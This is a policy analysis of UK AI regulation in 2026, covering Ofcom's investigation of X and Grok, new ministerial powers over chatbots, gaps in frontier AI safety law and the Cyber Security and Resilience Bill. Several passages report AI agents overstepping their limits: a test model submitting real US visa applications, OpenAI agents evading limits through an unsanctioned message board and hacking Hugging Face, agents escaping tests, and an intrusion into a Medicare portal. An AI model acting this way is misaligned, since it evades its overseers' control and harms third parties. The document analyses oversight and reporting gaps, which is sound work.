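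Digital Policy Alert slightly overstated the position when it summarised this as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction, because Ofcom was still demanding answers from xAI and considering whether to investigate its age checks for pornography. Ofcom does not appear to have opened that investigation. The government responded to the gap by seeking powers to bring more chatbots under the Act.

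Other authorities had more room to act against xAI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they built in adequate safeguards against harmful images. Data protection law applies to anyone who handles personal data, so the ICO did not have to show that Grok was a social network or a search engine. The European Commission had opened its own investigation on 26 January. On 6 February it also became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one, though this offence mainly targets individual users.

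In its next substantial update, on 14 October, Ofcom said it had found that accounts whose owners had not proved their age could still see pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed the fault immediately. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the problem had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about X's duties to protect children, without making any findings, to concentrate on illegal content. It may return to them if new information appears.

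*UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that the investigation had entered a new phase, in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its legal duties, and that Ofcom had disclosed new restrictions on Grok. It also cites a Reuters report that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. As of early December, it did not appear to have issued a provisional notice.

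### Ofcom's defence and its critics

Ofcom opened the case just a week after it first contacted X. It warned in February that investigations typically take months, and it argued that a fair process would make its final decision robust enough to "stick". This is a good argument about fines, because X can afford excellent lawyers and a rushed decision might not survive an appeal.

The argument is weaker when it comes to stopping harm while it is happening. In January Ofcom could not itself make X switch off the image-editing feature during the investigation. It could have asked a court for an interim order, but Griffiths says this requires a similar level of evidence to a full order. He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order providers to take temporary action in urgent cases, with safeguards. This power would be especially valuable for AI features, because a company can release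 a feature to millions of people overnight.

X restricted Grok three days after the investigation opened. Ofcom deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok by then and British ministers were publicly demanding action. The Reuters report suggests that the restrictions did not fully work.

Politicians were losing patience with Ofcom before the Grok case. In 2025 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, warned that it risked losing public trust if it did not use its powers (Wiggin's *Online chatbots*). In July 2026 the Lords committee opened an inquiry into the Act and how quickly Ofcom was enforcing it, citing evidence that the law was "not working as well as it should" (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK online safety regime and regulator face new parliamentary scrutiny*). De Souza told the committee that children thought the Act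 had made "no difference" to their lives online. She blamed a focus on harmful content rather than on how companies design their platforms. The investigation of X partly addresses her criticism, since a risk assessment is supposed to deal with design before a feature reaches the public.

Ofcom's record so far gives companies little reason to comply early. Pornhaven.ai blocked UK visitors and X repaired its age gates, and in both cases Ofcom moved on without a finding or a fine. This frees its staff for worse cases, but it also lets a company wait until Ofcom notices a fault and then fix it without being fined. Most of the small foreign companies that Ofcom has fined have not paid.

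A large fine on X would be a much better test of deterrence, because Ofcom expects big companies to pay and they usually have assets in Britain that it can pursue. Ofcom does not appear to have fined any of the largest platforms under the Act yet. Even a record penalty for X would do little about images that people make privately on xAI's standalone service.

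## The plan to bring standalone chatbots under the Act

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers use regulations to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, including standalone ones such as xAI's. The government opened a consultation on 8 December 2026 on how to do this. The new duties cannot start before 2027 and will cover only illegal content and crime.

### How ministers got the power

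On 15 February 2026, twelve days after Ofcom explained why it could not investigate standalone Grok, the government promised to amend the Crime and Policing Bill, a broad measure already before Parliament. It tabled the new clause on 2 March. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) states that work with Ofcom had revealed an "uneven application" of the Act to generative AI.

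The clause gave ministers a power to create duties for chatbot companies later, but imposed none itself. According to the Home Office, Ministry of Justice and DSIT's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the government chose this approach because ministers did not yet have the evidence to say which duties would work, and they did not want to wait for another suitable bill once they had it.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online, wanted Parliament to act at once. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), one of her amendments would have made it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to supply a chatbot that produced content promoting terrorism or to supply one without assessing that risk. Another would have banned manipulative techniques, such as making users feel guilty for ending a conversation.

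Lord Davies, for the Conservatives, asked who would go to prison: the engineer, the employee who pressed "publish", the chief executive, or perhaps Apple for listing the app in its store (Parallel Parliament). This uncertainty was a serious weakness in the drafting. The Institute had drawn harmful output from all 22 models in its jailbreak tests, so the offence, read literally, might have caught almost every developer.

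On 18 March, the Lords accepted the government's power by 83 votes to 64 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026) and also backed Kidron's offences (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, 2026). The Commons rejected the offences on 14 April (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026). The government instead offered a report on its progress, which Kidron dismissed as "process, not action" (Parallel Parliament).

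The bill became law on 29 April with the requirement for a progress report included. Ministers must give the report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have produced draft regulations by then. They will almost certainly have to provide the report, because the consultation does not end until late January.

### What the power allows

Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. Section 216A lets the Secretary of State amend "any provision" of that Act to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or to reduce the risk of harm from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, such as fraud.

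The second purpose matters because a chatbot can help with a crime without writing anything illegal. For example, an email in the style of a bank is harmless until the person who asked for it sends it to a victim as part of a fraud.

An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only a small part of it does so. That would include a supermarket's help bot. Kidron said officials had told her that they intended to narrow the definition in the regulations and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search.

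Under section 216A, ministers can:

- give AI providers duties like those of social networks and search services, including risk assessments and complaints procedures
- require them to report child sexual abuse material
- charge them fees towards Ofcom's costs
- let Ofcom demand information from them, investigate them and fine them
- exempt some kinds of service, or set thresholds below which duties do not apply

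Ministers can't change the Act's definition of harm. To regulate foreign services, they must apply the test of UK links that the Act already uses for social networks and search engines. Neither limit is very restrictive, since the definition already includes psychological harm and most popular chatbots have plenty of British users. The word "illegal" restricts ministers much more. For example, they can regulate a chatbot's design only as far as it relates to illegal content or crime.

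The regulations will also have to settle whose intention counts. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England only if someone intends to encourage it. Under section 192 of the Act, a provider judging a bot's output has to consider the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control the bot. The company behind a companion app presumably does not want its users to die, so messages from its chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide might not be "illegal content" under the Act.

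Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked ministers to promise to remove the need to prove human intent for AI-generated content. They can do this because section 216A specifically allows them to amend the Act's provisions on bots. If they don't, the regulations may fail in the cases that moved peers most, the suicides of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

### The consultation of December 2026

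According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), the government intends to close the gap and is asking how. It proposes a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. The harms it aims to address include child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, fraud, terrorist content, and material that encourages suicide or self-harm.

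The consultation covers which services the rules should apply to and what their providers should have to do. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) lists image, video and audio generators and "tools that act on a user's behalf" alongside chatbots. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds companion chatbots and code generators, and mentions targeted exemptions.

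The most novel tools on the list are AI agents, which act for a user. An agent could send the fraudulent emails as well as write them. If its user asked for that, the case would fit the power's second purpose well. It is less clear whether the power would cover an agent that broke the law without anyone asking it to, because the power refers to people's "use" of AI services for crime.

The consultation closes on 26 January 2027. The government says it will consider the responses and lay regulations in Parliament later that year.

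### A companion app before and after

Suppose a small company runs a text-only companion app with 200,000 British users, and the app has none of the features, such as web search or sharing, that would bring it under the Act. The company currently does not have to assess whether its chatbot might help a fraudster, and Ofcom cannot investigate the company if the chatbot does so.

Once regulations apply, the provider would have to assess the risk of illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Faegre Drinker (2026) also expects that the provider would have to let users report content, keep records and review them. To meet these duties, the provider might train the model to refuse more requests, screen its answers with a classifier, and pay someone to try to break these safeguards before each new version.

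Ofcom could then demand the risk assessment, investigate if it looked inadequate, and fine the company up to the Act's usual maximum.

The change would make a large difference to some conversations and none to others:

| What the app does | Provider's duty now | Provider's likely duty under the regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Writes messages for a user's romance scam | None | Assess and reduce the risk |
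| Urges a user to commit suicide | None | Assess and reduce the risk, if the regulations deal with intent |
| Praises a 14-year-old's starvation diet | None | Probably none |
| Makes a lonely adult feel guilty for logging off | None | None |

### Harms that would stay outside

The plan addresses only some chatbot harms, largely because of the choice of bill. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) quotes Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network. She said that rules made under a crime bill had to concern illegal activity, while the problems with chatbots also involved mental health and addiction. "So you end up with a partial solution," she said.

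The plan would protect children inconsistently. A social network that children are likely to use has to protect them from posts promoting eating disorders, although such posts are usually legal. A companion app would have no equivalent duty if its chatbot produced the same words, even though a child may trust the chatbot more than a stranger's post. Ian Murray, the online safety minister, said that families should have the same protection "from illegal content wherever it is". The plan would largely achieve that, but it would not give them the same protection from legal content that is harmful to children.

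Emotional dependence is even harder to fit into a law about illegal content, because it can develop over months without any unlawful messages. Ministers would not be able to use the power to make a company design a less habit-forming companion, even though Ofcom had published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), two weeks before the consultation opened.

### Other laws of 2026

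The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which also became law in April, fills part of this gap for children. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* explains that it adds section 214A to the Online Safety Act. The new section lets ministers require providers to block children under a chosen age from a service or particular features, or to impose curfews and screen-time limits. This power does not depend on illegal content, so ministers could use it to keep under-16s off companion apps.

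The same law lets ministers set the age at which children can consent to online services using their personal data, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. Ministers can choose any age from 13 to 16 and set different ages for different services, which could include chatbots.

Ministers had already consulted the public on such measures, including age restrictions on AI chatbots and limits on addictive design, according to DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026). The News International reports that the government now plans to ban chatbots from sexual interactions with minors and require breaks in use for under-18s. Stephenson Harwood's account of the timetable suggests that regulations under section 214A are due by about the summer of 2027.

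These rules would do more about dependence than anything in the December consultation. But they mostly control whether and for how long a child can use a chatbot, and after a compulsory break the child can return to the same conversation. They also rely on effective age checks and do nothing for vulnerable adults.

The Crime and Policing Act also created criminal offences that do not depend on Ofcom. It is now an offence to make or supply a nudification tool, and Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that other new offences cover generators of child sexual abuse material. These offences apply to companies as well as individuals, but they are much narrower than Kidron's because they target products made for abuse, not general chatbots that sometimes produce harmful output.

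Under another change, coroners in England and Wales will have to notify Ofcom of most deaths of children aged 5 to 17, so that it can order online services to preserve the child's data, which could help investigators. According to the government's memorandum, the automatic version of these orders can apply only to kinds of service that the Act regulates. Until ministers bring standalone chatbots under the Act, automatic orders might therefore not cover them, even if the child had spent hours talking to one.

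### Ministers' power to rewrite an Act

Section 216A is a "Henry VIII power", meaning that it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulation. Lord Davies called it "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers" and warned that a future government led by Reform UK might use it to remove all rules on AI. Woods told Yan that the proposed powers amounted to adding another third to the Online Safety Act.

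Both Houses must approve the regulations in draft. They can debate the merits of the regulations, despite Yan's report that they would not, but they cannot amend them. Kidron was therefore wrong to say that Parliament would have no oversight. Lord Hanson reminded peers that they could reject the regulations, though in practice Parliament almost never does. Because the vote is on the whole set, a member who supports most of the new rules will usually approve them all, including any they object to.

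The power's two purposes are a better safeguard. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist, told Yan that the amendments "aren't necessarily a blank cheque" because they concern specific harms. A minister who repealed every rule on AI would struggle to persuade a court that the aim was to reduce the risk of harm. Davies's fear is more realistic for exemptions, because section 216A expressly lets ministers exclude AI services from the Act's definitions. A future minister might exempt some chatbots that the Act already covers and argue that the remaining rules would work better.

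Clement-Jones wanted a stricter "super-affirmative" procedure, in which Parliament typically comments on a draft before ministers finalise it. This extra step would have been reasonable for such a wide power and would have caught mistakes early. Lord Russell, who had served on the committee that examines regulations, told peers that many were of "lamentable" quality. The government kept the ordinary procedure.

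### Duties written for social networks

Rei-Anderson warned in February that extending the Act might achieve little, because Parliament designed it to limit the spread of content between people. A chatbot's answers are unpredictable, so social networks' methods of assessing risk may not suit them. He also worried that companies would monitor private conversations to comply, and hoped ministers would not rush, since data protection law already offered another route.

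The government replies that regulations will allow "more tailored duties", and its proposal for a separate category of AI services suggests that it accepts the criticism. A sensible duty for a chatbot would cover testing before release and how well its safeguards withstand attack. Section 216A probably leaves enough room for such a duty, because it allows duties "corresponding or similar to" the existing ones. The privacy problem is harder to avoid. Some developers already screen conversations automatically, but a legal duty would give every provider a reason to do so, including small companies that may not keep the data secure.

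Rei-Anderson also asked how Hugging Face could assess every model on its site. The wording of section 216A, published a few days after he wrote, partly resolves this. Offering model files for download would probably not make a site an AI service, because the site generates nothing by doing so, but running the models for visitors would.

For other small developers, ministers can set thresholds or grant exemptions. They should be careful about exempting companies by size alone, because many of the worst nudification sites and companion apps are small. Exemptions based on what a service can do would be fairer. For example, a museum's chatbot that discusses only its paintings could reasonably have few duties, however many people use it.

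### Ofcom's capacity and the delay

Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that the regulator had about 450 people working on online safety and had written about nine major codes. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he described the new work coming on social media as "a complete inflection point". AI services would add to that work, and regulating them requires technical skills that are scarce and expensive. Ministers could use fees from AI companies to pay for more staff, though recruitment would take time.

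Kidron's broader complaint was that the government was adding duties to a system that already enforced its rules too slowly. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) provides some support. In it, the committee's chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child protection duties took effect. Nine months is a short time to judge such a law, but the finding is a reason not to expect quick results from chatbot regulations.

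Kidron also pointed out that Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, so a parent whose child is in danger has nowhere to go for help. The government has not answered this well. Regulations could make a company handle complaints about its own chatbot, but section 216A contains no explicit provision for an independent body to take up a particular child's case.

The objection about delay is the most convincing. Ministers argued in March that they needed the power to "move quickly", then took more than seven months after getting it to open a consultation. The change of prime minister and the break-up of DSIT in July may explain some of this. The regulations will come in 2027, and Ofcom will probably have to write or adapt codes before companies know exactly what to do. The codes on illegal harms began to apply 17 months after the original Act became law. Ofcom should be faster this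 time because it can build on those codes, but even if it took half as long, duties made in the summer of 2027 would not take full effect until 2028.

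## Risks that neither body can act on

Even if the Act covered standalone chatbots, Ofcom would oversee only services that people in Britain can use. A frontier model can be dangerous before release, while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally. The Institute may know about the danger if the developer has voluntarily given it access, but it cannot intervene.

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. They arise at different points in a model's life:

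- before training: no definition of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds
- during training and use inside the company: too few controls on either, or on containing a model under test
- before release: no statutory power to see the model, no independent check on the developer's safety claims, and no duty to produce evidence of safety
- at release: no power to restrict or halt it, and too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
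- after an incident: no duty to report it, and inadequate routes to compensation
- throughout: too little protection for whistleblowers

Other regulators have powers that narrow some of these gaps, but none was set up to judge whether a model is too dangerous.

### Training

The Institute can only ask a developer about its training plans, and Ofcom has no role until there is a service to regulate.

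The ICO can act at this stage if the training data includes personal information. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its models on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the ICO asked it to, and went ahead three months later with changes. The ICO can also audit a company, order it to stop using personal data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. British data protection law can apply to companies based abroad, as the Upper Tribunal ruled in October 2025 in the case of Clearview AI, an American company that had built a facial recognition database from pictures on the internet.

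The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) oversees whether developers use people's information lawfully. A developer could meet all of its requirements and still produce a model that helps a novice make a pathogen.

No British law sets a level of risk that a developer must not exceed. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds for the risks it would consider intolerable without further safeguards, then judges whether its own model has reached them. The committee argued that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government".

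Britain has set such limits for other industries. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has long treated a one in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the highest risk a hazardous plant should impose on a member of the public. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for frontier models. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

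A British threshold would therefore probably have to describe a capability, such as giving an untrained person substantial help with a biological weapon, and state what the developer must do once a model has that capability. Without such a rule, the Institute can report an alarming test result, but the result has no legal consequences.

### Use inside the company

A developer can use a model for its own work for months before releasing it to customers. Ofcom cannot regulate this use, because the Online Safety Act exempts tools that a business provides for its own staff. The Institute might be testing the model during this time, or might not know that it exists.

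Models can affect outsiders while a company is testing them internally. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. A safety law that applied only to public releases would not have covered it.

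For a developer with researchers in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, the closest existing power may be in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act requires employers to protect people outside the business from risks its work creates, as far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can prohibit an activity that risks serious personal injury. HSE does not appear to have used this power against an AI developer. It would need expertise it has had little reason to acquire, and a tribunal might find loss of control too uncertain a risk to justify a prohibition.

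### Staff who want to warn someone

Often only a company's own employees can see how it uses an unreleased model. The former OpenAI and Anthropic staff who gave evidence to MPs on 13 October had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe his case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and explain why American law did little for people like him. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect employees who report lawbreaking, but the risks that worried AI researchers were not yet illegal.

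British law protects whistleblowers somewhat better. The Employment Rights Act 1996 can protect a worker who discloses a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken, and a confidentiality agreement cannot remove that protection. But a company that ignores its own voluntary risk threshold has not breached a legal obligation, so a researcher who reported it would have to persuade an employment tribunal that she reasonably believed people were likely to be in danger.

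An AI developer's employee who wanted to warn of a risk would have to be careful about whom she told. British law protects workers most readily when they go to their employer or to a body on an official list. Ofcom and the ICO are on the list for the matters they regulate, but the AI Security Institute does not appear to be, although its staff would be best able to understand the warning. Most employees of American developers work in the United States and cannot use British employment law.

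### Release and the power to stop

No British regulator can order a developer to delay a release because the model is too dangerous. In October 2026 Narayan could only appeal to the companies. The Cabinet Office quoted him as saying, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

Regulators do have such powers over particular uses of AI. A company must meet legal requirements before selling software to diagnose or treat disease, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can have unsafe software withdrawn. These rules depend on what the maker intends its product to do. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside them if its developer does not present it as a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

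The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, which could include falsely claiming in public that a model was safe. But the authority cannot demand evidence of safety before a launch, and a developer that made no such claim would not have to prove that its model was safe.

Ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting energy supplies or health services. The regulations can require or prohibit almost anything, but they lapse within days unless Parliament approves them. No government appears to have used this power.

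Emergency regulations could probably shut down computers in a British data centre, but they would do little about a model running in Texas. They can also be made only when an emergency has begun or is about to begin, so a worrying test result a month before launch would rarely justify them.

*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that some peers want emergency powers, designed for AI, to shut down dangerous systems. It also reports the objection that British firms would still depend too heavily on foreign technology. The objection has some force, because cutting off a model that hospitals and banks relied on every day could itself do serious harm. Ministers would need to know in advance what could replace it. The objection is a reason to prepare carefully to use the power, but it gives Britain no way to act if the Institute believes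 a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees.

### Open weights

A power to halt a release would be most valuable just before a developer published a model's weights, because neither the Institute nor Ofcom could recall the copies afterwards.

Even a new law might not achieve much here. The committee observed that the majority of the most advanced models, open and closed, come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. It noted that Chinese developers in particular are increasingly releasing open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. A British order could delay a release by a company in London, but a company in Hangzhou could ignore it unless it had staff, assets or customers in Britain.

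Ministers have more influence over who uses such models in Britain. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the government floated a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors. Such a ban could keep a distrusted company's products out of the power grid. It would be less effective for open-weight models, because an engineer can download one without buying anything.

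### Customers and compensation

Existing regulators have the most power once a business uses a model. A few can also regulate that business's suppliers. For example, the Treasury can designate a technology company whose failure would threaten the financial system, and the financial regulators can then make rules for that company and give it directions. A model developer could be designated if enough banks came to depend on it.

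In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the law "patchy and confused". It finds that many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates their work. The committee also thinks developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems.

The committee's concerns included systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A worker dismissed in this way could take the employer to a tribunal, but both might be unable to find out why the system flagged the worker. The employer's contract with the developer might also leave the employer to pay the whole cost, even though the developer is usually the only party that can correct the model.

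Neither the Institute nor Ofcom can award compensation to victims, and Ofcom's fines go to the Treasury. People can sue for misuse of their personal data or for negligence, but to win a negligence claim they must prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 removes the need to prove carelessness when a defective product injures someone or damages private property. It is not clear that a model supplied over the internet counts as a product. The Act also does not cover a business's lost income, which may be the largest cost when an AI agent disrupts a company.

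### An AI agent breaks into a British company

Several AI agents escaped from tests in 2026. Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan about OpenAI's agents in September, in a letter that the House of Commons published. She wrote that the agents had got round their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board before they hacked Hugging Face. She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. She requested a reply by 18 September, but none appears to be public.

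The requirements depend mainly on whom the agent attacks. For example, an American developer might be testing an unreleased agent on computers in the United States when the agent reaches the open internet, breaks into a British supermarket chain, and copies the chain's staff records and the prices it pays suppliers.

The developer has no clear duty to tell anyone in Britain. The supermarket must report the loss of the staff records to the ICO within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to staff is high, the supermarket must also tell them. It does not have to report the loss of the price list, which contains no personal data, or tell the Institute anything.

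Victims that operate essential services, such as energy and health care, would also have to report serious disruption under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament, would extend those regulations.

| Victim | Main duties to report now | Change under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | The ICO, if the breach puts people's data at risk | None |
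| Electricity network or hospital trust | The ICO as above; also the sector's regulator, if the incident significantly disrupts the service | First report within 24 hours, also to the NCSC; covers incidents likely to have a significant effect |
| Large or medium-sized provider of IT support | The ICO as above | New duty to report significant incidents, on the same timetable |
| Telecoms company | The ICO as above; also Ofcom, for significant security compromises | Little |

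Police could investigate the serious break-in at the supermarket, though there might be no offender. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers attacks from abroad on computers in Britain, but its main offences require a person who knew that the access was unauthorised. The developer's engineers knew nothing about the break-in, and an AI agent cannot commit a crime.

British law would place more duties on the company that was attacked than on the developer whose agent carried out the attack. The ICO could investigate whether the supermarket had protected its staff records properly. Investigating the developer would be harder, because the ICO would have to show that British data protection law applied to a company that never meant to collect the records. If the victim were a telecoms company, Ofcom could investigate under telecoms security law, but it too would mainly examine the victim's defences.

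The Institute could offer help and study the agent if the developer agreed. The NCSC could advise the supermarket, but it is not a regulator.

No British regulator could order the developer to shut the agent down. The supermarket could disconnect its systems and ask a court for an injunction, but if the developer had no presence in Britain, an American court might have to enforce it.

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents at once and to repair any damage quickly. According to Hoefer, it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. American officials might therefore learn about an attack on a British company before British officials do.

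Britain's plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm are at an early stage. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that the government was "developing our plans" for them. The Cabinet Office warned the same day that a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments usually prepare for.

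A reporting duty would also depend on someone noticing the incident. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks pointed out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). She argued that mandatory reporting would have little effect unless companies also monitored their agents as they ran. The Institute itself took three days to notice what its agents had done in July, which supports her argument.

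### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the bill in November 2025 to protect essential services against cyber attacks of all kinds, with or without AI. As ministers told peers in July 2026, in a debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, it would bring three more types of business under the NIS Regulations:

- data centres above a certain size, which Ofcom would help to regulate
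- large load controllers, which manage significant flows of electricity to and from smart appliances
- large and medium-sized managed service providers, which run or support other organisations' IT systems

Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, companies whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) list further clauses on demanding information, financial penalties and enforcement. The maximum fine for breaching the main duties under the NIS Regulations would be £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

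Ministers deliberately left most businesses out of the bill. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)* records a minister explaining that the bill was for "keeping the lights on, the taps running and the NHS going". The government had written to Britain's 350 largest listed companies urging them to improve their defences, but it did not want to burden them where other measures were available. Leaving them out is reasonable for ordinary cyber attacks, because customers can go to another supermarket if one is attacked. It is less suitable for escaped AI agents, because they may break into whatever they find and an early warning from a supermarket could help protect a hospital.

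The bill would give ministers some of the missing power to stop an AI agent by letting them direct a regulated company to take particular steps on national security grounds. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Ministers could probably use this power to make an electricity company disconnect an AI agent from its network, but not to make an unregulated developer switch the agent off.

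It was doubtful from the start whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover AI developers. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that a foreign company can come under the bill by providing relevant services in Britain, so the harder question is whether supplying a model is a relevant service. Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of relevant digital services. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), she wanted to find out whether the definition already included large language models and chatbots. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that Lord Birt tried to add companies that create or distribute software.

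A developer might instead qualify as a critical supplier, but only if it were closely enough connected to the essential service. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, to reach beyond "immediate contractual suppliers" and include companies that supply an essential service through intermediaries. Without that change, a regulator could consider whether a developer qualified if it sold its model directly to a hospital trust, but would have more difficulty if the trust bought another company's scheduling software that ran on the model.

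### The AI clause of October 2026

On 19 October the government tabled a new clause on AI. A week earlier, Narayan had said ministers were considering how to strengthen the regime against AI-enabled cyber attacks and loss of control. They were looking at how organisations could identify and report near misses, and how to review incidents so that others could learn from them.

Accounts of the clause differ over how far it goes. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article critical of the clause, Smith (2026) writes that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models, and sanction them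 if they refused.

These accounts are compatible if the first describes the government's purpose and the second describes the most that ministers could do. Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model's developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. On that reading, the bill could cover a foreign developer because a British essential service depended on its model, but probably not merely because the model was powerful or because the developer's agent had hacked a supermarket.

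Smith is therefore probably right that the clause could reach foreign developers, but "anywhere in the world" suggests too wide a range of them. It would most likely reach the largest American companies, since British hospitals and power companies are most likely to use their models. Smith applies the same argument to open-weight models, but it is weaker there because a developer that has only posted files for anyone to download may not be supplying an energy company that uses them in the ordinary sense.

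A designated developer would be easier to hold to account than most of the foreign websites that Ofcom has fined, since it would have British customers to lose. But it might keep its best models out of Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. Those figures do not measure what this clause would do, but they suggest that heavier regulation could delay or prevent some releases in Britain.

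If the clause works as Smith describes, it could partly fill three of the committee's ten gaps: access to models, independent verification and incident reporting. Inspectors could examine a model without the developer's consent, which the Institute cannot do. But there is no sign that the clause would set risk thresholds, let anyone halt a release, or give whistleblowers more protection. It is also part of a cyber security law, so it would be an awkward basis for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

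### What remains to be decided

Much of the clause's effect will depend on secondary legislation, which the government plans to draft after consulting industry. Baker told Muncaster that the success of a reporting regime would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier", and how it defined an incident. Near misses are especially hard to define. When a safeguard blocks an agent from taking a forbidden action, the safeguard has worked, and a busy developer might see thousands of such attempts a day. But if companies reported only successful attempts, officials would learn little until an agent had already done something serious.

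Leaving definitions to regulations makes sense because regulations would be quicker to update than an Act as agents change. But Parliament has to approve the power before it knows who will have to report what. Clement-Jones objected to a related provision that would let ministers use regulations to change how Parliament scrutinises codes of practice under the bill. His amendment responded to a recommendation from the Lords committee on delegated powers, according to UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026).

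The duties of critical suppliers are also unsettled. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, complained to MPs that the bill would let regulators designate such suppliers but set no baseline duties for them. It also criticised the bill for leaving out the public sector. Burnham's amendment of 30 November would commit the government to review that omission, but not to correct it.

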